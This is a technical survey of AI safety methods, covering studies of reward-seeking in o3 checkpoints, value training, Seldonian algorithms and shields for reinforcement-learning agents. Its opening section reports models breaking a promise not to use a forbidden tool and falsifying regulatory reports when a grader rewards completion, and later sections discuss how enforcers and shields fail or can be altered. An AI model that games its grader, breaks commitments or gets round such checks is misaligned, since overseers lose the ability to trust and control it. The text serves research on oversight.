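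Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about a fictional world. In this world the grader rewards one thing and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies the same tasks and calculated

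gap = R(grader wants f, leadership wants the opposite) − R(leadership wants f, grader wants the opposite),

where R is the share of responses that have the feature f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Two parties are necessary because a model that hears only about the grader might assume that users want the same thing, and comply for their sake.

In most of the tests, f was a trivial choice of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, grew during training. When the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little.

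Two further tasks tested more serious misconduct. In the first, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds it needs the tool to finish the job. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The second task, which tempts the model to falsify regulatory reports, produced a similar pattern.

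The late checkpoint broke its promise at a rate close to 87% before it had seen any of the documents, so the documents did not make an honest model dishonest. The 9% is striking because it shows that the checkpoint could keep its promise and did so mostly when it expected a reward.

This evidence has several limits. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. On two of the four main coding evaluations, the rise was smaller and the evidence mixed. The method also has errors. When Højmark and colleagues tested it on a model they had trained to please users, it showed that model leaning slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. They suspect that the training had not fully worked. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before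 and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The effect may depend on the model or on how much reinforcement learning it has had.

If the effect is real, it is hard to train away. Developers normally correct a wrong lesson by adding training examples in which it and the right lesson lead to different scores. But a model that predicts its grader correctly will score well on those examples too. Højmark and colleagues worry that such training may only update the model's beliefs about what the grader rewards in particular settings. More varied training may even make the problem worse. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, including seeking reward.

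### The case for training values in

Training with a reward signal is still the only practical way to enforce many values, because nobody can write them as rules. The Model Spec explains sycophancy with a short description and a handful of examples. Most people will understand these, but turning them into a formula that a run-time filter could check would be very difficult. A reward signal requires only a person or model that can tell better answers from worse ones.

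Training can also affect behaviour in situations that nobody anticipated. Researchers already knew that models trained to write insecure code may start giving harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that good behaviour can spread in the same way. They listed fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm, and generated realistic conversations that tested these traits, each with its own criteria for a good response. In one, a user asks about a medical study that the model had supposedly cited earlier, and the model should plainly retract the claim and not invent a new citation.

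These conversations made up only 5% of the training data. The researchers compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on ordinary data alone. The new model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that they had not trained for, and its scores across all 53 were on average 9.1 percentage points higher. The evaluations covered deception and reward hacking, and Jagadeesh and colleagues note that they also covered sycophancy. When the researchers restricted the conversations to health, the model still improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of reward hacking in code, an improvement that a filter for medical advice would not have produced.

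The improvement was also fairly durable. Prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona did less damage to it than to the comparison model. Further training on bad medical advice also did less damage, but the comparison model in that test had not gone through reinforcement learning, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the traits.

Samyani and Jozdien's *Beneficial Trait RL* (2026) reproduced the core results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, using their own data. The effect was much weaker on other models. They suspect their data was not good enough to teach those models much, and that newer models have less room to improve.

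### What training can promise

Developers can expect training of this kind to improve average behaviour on inputs like those they have tested. That is valuable, and it may be enough for values such as politeness or candour about haiku.

Putting values in the training objective cannot guarantee that any particular answer will be acceptable. Even in the favourable results of Jagadeesh and colleagues, three of the 53 evaluations got significantly worse. An average can also improve while rare failures continue. Suppose that ChatGPT gives ten responses a week to each of 500 million users, and that one response in a million encourages somebody to do something dangerous. The model would produce 5,000 such responses a week, but it would almost certainly pass a test with a thousand prompts.

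An assurance about one version's behaviour also does not carry over to the next. OpenAI's primary reward signal restrained sycophancy before April 2025, but stopped doing so effectively after several changes that each looked like an improvement. Trained behaviour can weaken even without retraining, as when the coding agent's refusal rate fell after it accumulated strategies from its past work.

A developer who wants more than a good average can state the value as a separate limit instead of including it in the weighted sum, and release a model only if the data show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the model stays within that limit. Seldonian algorithms do this, but they require developers to define the value in a way a computer can measure, which developers can avoid when the value is part of the training objective.

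## Testing a constraint before release: Seldonian algorithms

A Seldonian algorithm is a machine-learning method that returns a model only if a test on data not used in training shows, at a chosen confidence level, that the model meets a constraint. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues proposed the approach in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019) and named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. It works entirely at design time, so it does not check a model's individual decisions after the model has passed.

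The user chooses a measure of the unwanted behaviour, a limit on it, and the largest acceptable chance that the algorithm will return a model that exceeds the limit. A weighted penalty is harder to choose, because the user has to decide how much the constraint should matter relative to the main task.

### An accurate but unfair model

Thomas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simulated employer that predicts job applicants' aptitude from their résumé scores. Each score is the applicant's true aptitude plus random noise. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and the groups are the same size.

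The straight line that best fits these data predicts an aptitude of two thirds of the résumé score, because an extreme score is partly luck. The average prediction is therefore 2/3 for group A, which is 1/3 too low, and −2/3 for group B, which is 1/3 too high. The line favours group B by 0.67 on a scale that runs roughly from −3 to 3, even though the data are unbiased, neither group is a minority and the model is not given the applicant's group. The gap would be the same with an infinite amount of data.

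A penalty can shrink the gap, but Thomas and colleagues needed a penalty weight of about 4.9 to reduce it to 0.1 on average, and they found that weight only by generating far more data than a real employer would have. An employer can choose a limit of 0.1 without that analysis, because the limit is in the same units as the predictions.

### The requirement and the steps

A Seldonian algorithm has to satisfy

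Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm and a(D) is the model it returns. The function g measures how far a model is over the limit, so a model is acceptable when g ≤ 0. For equal error rates, g could be |FNR₁ − FNR₂| − ε, the gap in false-negative rates minus the largest gap allowed. The largest acceptable chance of returning a model that breaks the constraint is δ.

The randomness comes from sampling the data. A given model either meets the constraint or doesn't, but an unlucky sample can make a violating model appear to meet it. If someone collected many data sets and ran the algorithm on each, at most a fraction δ of the runs should return a model that violates the constraint.

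The limit and δ are easy to confuse when both are 5%. A model that meets the limit may still commit a violation in one case out of twenty. Because δ is also 5%, up to 5% of runs may return a model whose true violation rate is above the limit.

The basic algorithm has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts. For the hiring example, Thomas and colleagues used 20% for the search and 80% for the test.
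2. Use the first part to find one candidate model that does well on the main task and looks likely to pass the test.
3. Apply the candidate to the second part and calculate an upper bound on g that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less. Otherwise return "no solution found".

The split is necessary because, in a search through many models, some will look acceptable by luck. If twenty bad models each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. A developer who keeps adjusting a rejected model and retesting it on the same data has the same problem.

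When the algorithm returns "no solution found", the user normally keeps the existing system. This outcome is acceptable by mathematical definition, even though the existing system may be unfair. Thomas and colleagues concede that the approach may not work when someone has to make a new decision and has nothing to fall back on.

The guarantee also covers the whole procedure, including runs that return no model. If every candidate the search can find breaks the constraint, the algorithm will return nothing in at least 95% of runs. This satisfies the guarantee, but every model it does return will break the constraint.

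### Calculating the margin

The safety test has to turn an observed violation rate into an upper bound on the true rate. Hoeffding's inequality does this for independent cases whose measurements fall in a known range, whatever their distribution. If each case counts as 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of held-out cases. Take a permitted violation rate of 5% and a δ of 0.05, so that ln(1/δ) is about 3. With 1,000 cases, the margin is √(3/2000), or about 3.9 percentage points. The observed rate must therefore be about 1.1% or lower.

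| Held-out cases | Margin (percentage points) | Highest observed rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 5.0 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 1.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 3.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.4 | 4.6% |

With fewer than 600 cases, even a spotless record fails. Halving the margin takes four times as much data.

Because of the margin, the test rejects many acceptable models. A model with a true violation rate of 3% is well within the limit, but on 1,000 cases it will commit about 30 violations. The test allows 11, so the model will almost certainly fail. On 10,000 cases it will commit about 300 violations and the test allows 377, so it will almost certainly pass. A developer with only 1,000 cases must either keep the old system or find a model with a true rate of around 1%, which may perform worse on the main task.

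Student's t-test gives a smaller margin because it uses the spread in the data instead of assuming the worst case. It would allow 39 violations in 1,000. But it assumes that the average is roughly normally distributed, which can be badly wrong for small samples and rare events. If ten cases contain no violations, the measured spread is zero and so is the upper bound. A model with a true violation rate of 10% has a 35% chance of producing that result.

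Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations quasi-Seldonian. In the hiring example, with a limit of 0.1, the Hoeffding version needed data on about 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time. The t-test version needed about 10,000 and still kept its failure rate below 5%. Most developers probably have enough data only for the approximate guarantee.

### Student grades and equal error rates

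Thomas and colleagues then used real data on 43,303 students from Brazil to predict average grades over three semesters, on a scale from 0 to 4, from scores on nine entrance exams. They constrained the average prediction errors for men and women to differ by at most 0.05, with δ = 0.05.

Linear regression, a neural network and a random forest all favoured men, by 0.27 to 0.28 grade points. A penalty with a weight of 0.1 reduced the gap only to 0.26. A weight of 1 reduced the average gap to 0.04, but Thomas and colleagues judged that the gap still exceeded the limit too often. The quasi-Seldonian versions had gaps of 0.03 or less, but their predictions were slightly less accurate overall.

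Each method was trained 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time. These training sets are nearly identical, so the results are good evidence that the method reduces the gap but weak evidence that it fails at most 5% of the time.

Their second experiment tests the failure rate better. They drew 250 training sets of each size and trained models to predict whether a student's average would reach 3.0, under five definitions of fairness. The Seldonian algorithms broke the constraint in fewer than 5% of trials for every definition. Two existing methods for fair classification, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each produced unfair models under at least one definition. With small data sets, the Seldonian algorithms sometimes returned no model or a less accurate one. The limits, chosen for illustration, were also loose and allowed false-negative rates to differ by up to 20 percentage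 points.

The safety test applies the model to thousands of past cases before release, so it can measure the gap in false-negative rates between groups, whereas a check on single actions cannot enforce equal rates.

For a lender, the calculation could work as follows. Pair each creditworthy applicant from one group with a creditworthy applicant from the other. Record 1 if the model wrongly refuses only the first, −1 if it wrongly refuses only the second, and 0 otherwise. The average is the gap in false-negative rates. The measurements now span a range of 2, and the gap could go in either direction, so the margin becomes

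2√(ln(2/δ) / 2m),

where m is the number of pairs. With 1,000 pairs, this is 8.6 percentage points, so a model could not pass a 5-point limit even if the observed rates were identical. It takes about 3,000 pairs to pass at all, and with 10,000 the observed gap must be 2.3 points or less. The smaller group determines the number of pairs, which makes the guarantee hardest to obtain for small minorities.

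The lender seldom learns whether the people it refused were creditworthy, so it may have to test only on people it approved. The guarantee then covers only those people, not all applicants.

Some constraints cannot be satisfied together. In the hiring example, true aptitude differs by 2 between the groups on average, so no model can give both groups the same average prediction and the same average error. A Seldonian algorithm asked for both should almost always return "no solution found". That is more useful than a model that violates one of the constraints without warning, but the user still won't know whether the constraints conflict or there is too little data. Thomas and colleagues list how to explain why no solution was found as an open problem.

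### Insulin doses

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a common formula for the dose is

dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates / CR,

where CF and CR are settings for the individual patient. If CR is too low, the patient injects too much insulin, and the resulting low blood sugar can be fatal. Thomas and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could improve these settings safely, using a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials.

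A simulated patient started with a physician's range for each of two settings and used a random pair of values from those ranges each day. The algorithm could replace the ranges with one of 27 narrower combinations only if it was 95% confident that low blood sugar would not become more common. It estimated how each option would have performed by giving more weight to past days whose settings were more likely under that option. Because there were so few options, it could test them all without splitting the data, using a stricter confidence level for each test to keep the combined chance of error within 5%.

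In 200 trials, the algorithm never chose settings that made low blood sugar more common. A comparison algorithm without the constraint often did, especially with little data, even though its reward penalised low blood sugar. The constrained algorithm made its first changes after about a month of data and always made one after five months. It began making frequent changes at around 75 days, about when the comparison algorithm became reliable, so the constraint caused little delay. Results for ten simulated adults and four definitions of harm were similar.

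These are simulations with a simple dosing formula, and Thomas and colleagues warn against using the algorithm on patients as it stands. The constraint is also relative to the patient's original settings, so a patient whose original settings are dangerous keeps them until there is enough evidence for a change.

### Language models

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, applied the method to language models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. They used human comparisons of responses to train one model that scores helpfulness and another that scores harm. The search maximises helpfulness, using an automatically adjusted penalty to keep a deliberately pessimistic estimate of average harm below a limit. The algorithm returns the resulting model only if it passes a separate t-test on held-out prompts.

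In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the algorithm never returned an unsafe model, which is only just enough to suggest a failure rate below 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment shows that the search found acceptable models, but not that the test would have stopped a bad one. In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues compared the Seldonian method with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a safety test, at five limits. The Seldonian method met all five, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest, but they ran each comparison only once.

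A bigger limitation is that the constraint applies to average harm, so many harmless responses can offset a very harmful one. If 99 responses score −1 and one scores +50, the average is −0.49, which meets a limit of zero. A developer could avoid this by limiting the share of harmful responses instead.

Dependence on the model that scores harm is harder to avoid. As with user ratings in the GPT-4o update, the same measure is used for both training and testing, and held-out prompts do not solve this problem. The guarantee therefore applies to the score, and its relevance to actual harm depends on how well the two agree. Thomas and colleagues likewise say that their framework does not address unwanted behaviour that the user never considered.

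Many companies use models that somebody else trained. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate an existing one from a third party. A buyer could test such a model on held-out data, but could only reject it if it failed. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) deals with part of this problem by transforming the data before anyone trains on them. Its guarantee limits how much the rate of positive predictions can differ between groups, for every model trained on the transformed data. The proof assumes access to the best possible method of inferring people's group from those data, but in practice developers have to approximate this method.

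### When the population changes

All these guarantees assume that cases after release resemble the test cases. A change in the mix of people can be enough to break them. Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of cases in group A and 8% in group B, and the limit on the overall error rate is 5%. If group A makes up 80% of the test data, the overall rate is 3.2%. If group A makes up only 40% of the people who use the released system, the overall rate rises to 5.6%, although the error rate within each group is unchanged.

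Developers can allow for this if they can predict the new mix of groups. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes a Seldonian method by Giguere and colleagues that takes the expected group proportions, or a range for them, and calculates the safety bound for that future population. The method does not cover changes in how people within a group behave.

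To handle other gradual changes, *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) replaced the estimate of past performance with a forecast. The algorithm estimates how a candidate policy would have performed at each point in the past, fits a trend to those estimates and projects it forward with a margin of error. It adopts the candidate only if the low end of the candidate's forecast is above the high end of the current policy's.

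The test used a simulated recommendation system whose user's interests changed with the seasons. Adopting a policy worse than the original counted as a violation, and the target was a violation rate of at most 5%.

| Speed of change | Safety test that assumes no change | Safety test with a forecast | Forecast without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 9.4% |
| Slow | 19.8% | 4.7% | 37.6% |
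| Medium | 15.3% | 6.4% | 40.2% |
| Fast | 11.9% | 6.6% | 38.6% |

The forecast helped a great deal, although violations slightly exceeded the target at the two higher speeds. Surprisingly, the test that assumes no change did worst when change was slow. Chandak and colleagues explain that fast change makes the data noisier, which widens the margins, so the algorithm keeps the original policy more often. When change is slow, the margins are narrower, so the algorithm is more likely to accept a new policy based on outdated estimates.

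Chandak and colleagues' method assumes that performance changes smoothly and that the system's own actions do not cause the change. The second assumption fails for many deployed systems. If a lender's model wrongly refuses many people from one group, others in that group may stop applying. The next data set will then contain fewer of them, and the next model may serve them even worse. The safety test also becomes harder to pass, because a smaller group means a wider margin. If the algorithm then returns "No solution found", the lender would keep using the model that drove people away.

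Chittepu and colleagues note that users may also rephrase harmful requests to evade detection, so prompts that were rare in the test data can become common after release.

A developer can include some later effects in the constraint. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a Seldonian classifier that limits the delayed impact of its decisions, which a lender might measure by borrowers' finances several years after a loan. This requires data on how earlier decisions turned out, which developers of a new kind of system often lack. The developer can also repeat the safety test as new data arrive, but the test offers no protection between runs, and the chance of wrongly approving at least one model grows with the number of tests.

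## Blocking unsafe actions while a system learns: shields

A safety test before release cannot protect people from a system that learns by acting, such as a reinforcement-learning agent, because it learns which actions are harmful by trying them.

A shield checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that would make it impossible to keep the system safe. Engineers compute the shield beforehand from a safety rule and a model of the environment, so it works even before the agent has learned anything. A shield is a structural constraint, subject to the general limits of run-time enforcement.

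### What enforcers can and cannot do

An enforcer that can only halt a program can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a certain number of seconds for a shared resource. This is a safety property because a violation happens at a definite moment, but the enforcer cannot prevent the violation because time keeps passing after the program halts. If the rule counts program steps instead of seconds, the enforcer can apply it, because a halted program takes no more steps. Basin et al. (2012) refine the theory by separating actions that an enforcer can prevent from those it can only observe. An enforcer in a self-driving car, for example, can prevent acceleration but can only observe a child stepping into the road.

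*More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses enforcers that can suppress an action while the program keeps running, or insert actions of their own. They can therefore enforce some requirements that are not safety properties. Suppose an agent moves money with two instructions, a debit followed by a credit, and every debit must have a matching credit. After the debit alone the books are wrong, but a later credit would correct them, so the run is never beyond repair. An enforcer that can only halt the program must either allow the debit with no guarantee that the credit will follow, or refuse all debits. An enforcer that can suppress and insert actions can hold the debit back until the agent issues the credit, then release both. This works only for actions that can be delayed, which rules out most steering and braking.

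Schneider describes two alternatives to watching a program as it runs. Static analysis examines the program beforehand and tries to prove that no possible run breaks the rule. If the proof succeeds, the program needs no enforcer. Program rewriting inserts checks into the program's code so that, for instance, it never attempts an illegal memory access. The rewritten program must otherwise behave like the original, and people have to trust the rewriting tool.

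Static analysis has more information than a monitor because it can consider runs that have not happened. However, a proof about one version of a learning system does not cover the next. Könighofer and colleagues argue that nobody can verify a learning system's safety in advance, because its behaviour is not yet known, so engineers monitor and correct it during operation.

None of these powers lets an enforcer establish equal error rates by judging each run separately. Suppose that each loan decision is one run, and that two groups contain 100 creditworthy applicants each. A lender that wrongly refuses ten people in each group has equal error rates, and so does a lender that approves all 200. A test that matched the requirement would therefore have to pass every decision by both lenders. But it would then also pass every decision by a lender that refuses the same ten people in one group and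 approves everyone in the other, even though that lender's error rates differ by ten percentage points.

### Planning ahead

A monitor that steps in only when the next action would break a rule is often too late for a physical system. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff. The car has to slow down long before it reaches the edge, before it has broken any rule.

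A shield therefore needs an environment model that describes what can follow each action. The model can leave out details that do not affect safety, and the basic method does not need probabilities. But the model must include every outcome that can really happen.

The engineers then treat the problem as a game. In each round, the system picks an action and the environment picks any outcome that the model permits. The system wins if it never reaches an unsafe state. To find the states from which it can always win, whatever the environment does, a computer follows these steps:

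1. Start with the set W of all states that satisfy the safety rule.
2. Remove any state in which every available action could lead outside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield allows an action a in a state s only if every possible next state is in W:

allowed(s) = {a : next(s, a) ⊆ W}.

Each state left in W has at least one allowed action that leads to another state in W, so the agent always has a safe action available. The Petri-net constraints in Basir's Social Responsibility Stack, which use diagrams of how a system moves between conditions, are similarly meant to keep bad outcomes unreachable.

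Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield also interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model and everything observed so far, that action could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards. This guarantee is relative to the model, however. A vague model also fits environments that do not exist, so a shield based on it may block actions that are safe in reality.

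### A water tank

Suppose a learning system controls the inflow valve of a small water tank. Levels 1 to 4 are safe, level 0 is dry and level 5 or above is an overflow. In each step, an open valve raises the level by 1 or 2, and a closed one lowers it by 0 or 1.

| Level | Possible levels after "open" | Possible levels after "closed" | What the shield allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3 | 1, 0 (dry) | Open |
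| 2 | 3, 4 | 2, 1 | Open or closed |
| 3 | 4, 5 (overflow) | 3, 2 | Closed |
| 4 | 5, 6 (overflow) | 4, 3 | Closed |

Every safe level has at least one safe action, so W contains all four levels. The system has a choice only at level 2, where it can learn which setting saves more energy.

Now suppose that an open valve could add anything from 1 to 4. Level 1 no longer has a safe action, because opening the valve could cause an overflow and closing it could leave the tank dry, so the computer removes level 1 from W. At level 2, opening the valve could also cause an overflow, and closing it could lower the water to level 1. The computer therefore removes level 2, then level 3 and level 4 for the same reason. W is now empty, so no shield can guarantee that this tank stays safe. A controller might still run it for years by luck, but the engineers know before switching it on that the tank is too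 small for the valve.

Alshiekh and colleagues use a larger version, with a 100-litre tank and a valve that must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at up to two litres per second could add six litres. If a monitor acted only when the tank was nearly full, the valve might have just opened. Then either the tank would overflow or the valve would have to close before its three seconds were up.

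### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield placed before the agent's decision gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. One placed after the decision lets the agent choose freely and replaces any unsafe choice. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the list works only with learning algorithms that can restrict their choices to it. Replacement works with any algorithm, including one that no longer learns, but it can bias what the agent learns.

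This bias arises because the engineers have to decide how to score an action that the agent chose but never carried out. Suppose the agent picks "open" at level 3 and the shield closes the valve. If the engineers penalise "open", the agent learns to avoid it without ever causing an overflow, although Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe choices may remain in its final behaviour. The engineers can instead credit "open" with the reward that followed, but the agent may then come to prefer "open" at level 3 because choosing it has always turned out well.

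In both cases, the shield has to stay in place after training. Even if the agent has a long record without accidents, removing the shield could cause an overflow the same day, because the agent built that record while shielded.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof behind a shield covers every sequence of allowed actions, so it holds however the agent chooses among them. Engineers can retrain the agent, give it a memory or replace it, and the table for the water tank will still be correct. This is an advantage over a test like the Seldonian one, which certifies a particular model and has to be repeated for each new model.

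The guarantee holds only if every action passes through the shield and the agent cannot alter the shield. Schneider states both conditions for enforcers in general. He also warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that a rule about sending covers only the ways its writers have identified.

The guarantee holds only if the environment model is correct. Suppose the tank's open valve can actually add 3. The shield still allows "open" at level 2, so the level may rise to 5. The agent may even learn to open the valve at level 2 whenever it can, if its reward favours a full tank. With a correct model, the shield would only have had to require "closed" at level 2 to prevent this.

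Alshiekh and colleagues make this limit explicit in their mathematics. If the environment does something that the model excludes, the system counts as having won the game, whatever happens next. The shield only has to work in environments that fit the model, so the proof gives no guarantee after such an event.

Monitoring can sometimes reveal the error before it does harm. If the valve adds 3 at level 1, the tank reaches level 4, which is safe but impossible according to the model. A monitor that compares each outcome with the model could detect this, and engineers could then compute a new shield. This depends on luck, however, since the first unexpected rise might just as well happen at level 2. Könighofer and colleagues describe a method by Fulton and Platzer that goes further and guides the agent back towards states the model covers. This makes unsafe behaviour less likely but does not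 rule it out.

### Allowing a small risk

The basic shield blocks every action that could eventually lead to harm, however unlikely the harm. On an icy road, it might block every action except standing still. If sliding is possible even then, no such shield exists. Many developers therefore want a shield that keeps the probability of harm below a limit, such as 1%.

One common type of shield blocks an action if it is too much riskier than the safest one available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that such shields do not guarantee any overall level of safety, because small risks add up. For example, suppose the limit for a whole trip is a 10% chance of an accident, and a shield allows any action with at most a 2% chance. An agent that takes ten 2% risks on one trip has about an 18% chance of an accident (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

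Keeping a record of past risks helps, but Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a probability limit and never interfere with a safe agent. Their proof uses a small example, retold here with roads. A coin toss sends a car down one of two roads. Each road has a safe route and a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the permitted probability of a crash is 50%. An agent that takes the shortcut on only one road, whether left or right, crashes half the time, which is within the limit, but an agent that takes the shortcut on whichever road it is sent down always crashes.

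When the car is on the left road, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done on the right one. If it allows both shortcuts, it lets through the agent that always crashes, but if it blocks either, it interferes with an agent that was within the limit. Requiring equal error rates causes the same difficulty, because both requirements depend on things that did not happen in the observed run.

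Developers therefore have to choose which safe agents to restrict. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the roads an agent does not take, and in Heck and colleagues' experiments such shields were no more permissive than the basic kind. Optimistic shields assume the best. They blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions in the experiments, but they offer a weaker guarantee. A compromise shield allows the shortcut on the left road and always blocks it on the right. This keeps the crash probability within 50%, and allowing anything more would exceed that limit. Heck and colleagues build shields of this kind step by step from records of past behaviour. The shields are safe at every stage and become more permissive over time, but they may need a very large number of records.

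### Estimating the model from data

Probabilistic shields rely on the probability of each outcome, which engineers usually have to estimate from data. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) calculate a range for each probability instead of a single figure. Their shield allows only behaviour that would stay within the risk limit for every combination of values in those ranges. The risk therefore stays within the limit if the ranges contain the true probabilities, which they do with a chosen level of confidence.

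Data alone cannot prove that an outcome is impossible. If engineers open the tank's valve 1,000 times and never see a rise of 3, a standard 95% confidence interval for its probability still includes values up to about 0.4%. A shield that must rule out all risk therefore needs a further assumption. For example, if every possible outcome is assumed to occur at least 1% of the time, 1,000 openings would almost certainly have revealed a rise of 3 if it were possible.

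A large model also needs more data for each estimate. If it has 1,000 uncertain probabilities and there must be 95% confidence that all the ranges are correct, each range must hold with 99.995% confidence.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their method on two versions of each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields based on single estimates often broke the safety limit with few or moderate numbers of samples, although the agents earned good rewards. The robust shields met the limit throughout, but with few samples they reduced the agents' rewards, and in one Pacman task there was at first too little data to build a shield. With more samples, the robust shields' results came close to those of a shield built from the true probabilities. Each measurement used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, so the evidence for safety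 comes mainly from the proof.

In these experiments, a simulator supplied the samples before training began. Without a simulator, the agent must collect data in the real environment, where mistakes have real consequences. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) therefore updates the shield during training. It assumes that engineers know which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. The shield starts from rough estimates, and the software recalculates it every 1,000 episodes from the agent's experience.

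A cautious shield blocks actions about which it has little data, so the agent never tries them and never collects the data needed to tell whether they are dangerous or merely unfamiliar. In a simulated aircraft task, cautious shields produced less safe behaviour than optimistic ones because they kept the agent on a mediocre route it had explored early on.

Brorholt and colleagues deal with this by letting the agent ignore the shield in about one step in twenty and pick any action at random. This improves exploration but gives up the shield's main benefit, the guarantee that the agent never takes a forbidden action. That may be acceptable for a robot in a padded laboratory, but it is hard to justify for a car on a public road.

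Each configuration ran 100 times, and the results depended on the shield's lookahead. In the "crossroads" task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a higher-reward road where the danger appears late. In "gravity", it gets more reward by passing close to a gravity well that may pull it in.

| Steps of lookahead | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
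|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 50 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 13.2% | 19.36 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In crossroads, a lookahead of 50 steps was no better than one of 6, because neither reached the danger. In gravity, each increase in lookahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward, and at 200 steps it earned almost nothing. Part of this loss comes from uncertainty about the probabilities. With a shield that used the true probabilities, the agent earned a reward of 19.86 and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield and a lookahead of 100, it earned 8.27 and 4.0% were unsafe. Without any shield, it earned 30.35, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe.

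### When the shield itself is learned

Some researchers train the shield as well as the agent, without an explicit model of the environment. *PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) gives the agent a budget for expected harm. A neural network, the critic, learns to estimate how much future harm each action will bring. If the agent's plan would exceed the remaining budget, the shield mixes in the action with the lowest estimated harm until the average harm fits the budget.

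The resulting guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. The expected cost is at most

x + 2Δ / (1 − γ),

where x is the budget, Δ is the critic's largest error over all states and actions, and γ is a number just below 1 that sets how much future cost counts. If γ is 0.99, an error of 0.1 adds 20 to the bound. The cost limits in the experiments were 5 and 10, so even a fairly accurate critic could make the guarantee useless. Nor can developers readily measure Δ, since they would need to know the true future cost of every action.

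The method did much better in practice than this bound suggests. In two of six simulated robot tasks, the average cost stayed below the limit throughout training, and in two others it did so after the first few steps. In the remaining two, where the robot had to steer around hazards to a goal, the method was safer than all but one of its competitors, and that one earned very little reward. In the harder of these two tasks, however, the spread across three training runs extended above the limit. These test results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about situations the critic was not trained on.

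An ordinary shield stays correct when the agent changes because it does not depend on anything the agent has learned. This property made shields attractive for adaptive systems, but a learned shield loses it. If its critic keeps learning from the agent's experience, a change in the agent's behaviour changes the critic's data, and the critic may become less accurate about actions the agent no longer takes. The learned shield's guarantee also covers only an average, like the harm limit that Chittepu and colleagues set for language models.

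Repeated updates also cause a statistical problem. Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate from data the states in which an agent can stay safe with high probability. Their proof covers a set of states fixed in advance, but their software searches for a good set and keeps updating the shield with the same data. They acknowledge that the guarantee does not carry over to this procedure without a further argument. Developers who keep retesting a rejected model on the same held-out data face a similar problem.

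### Learning speed and reward

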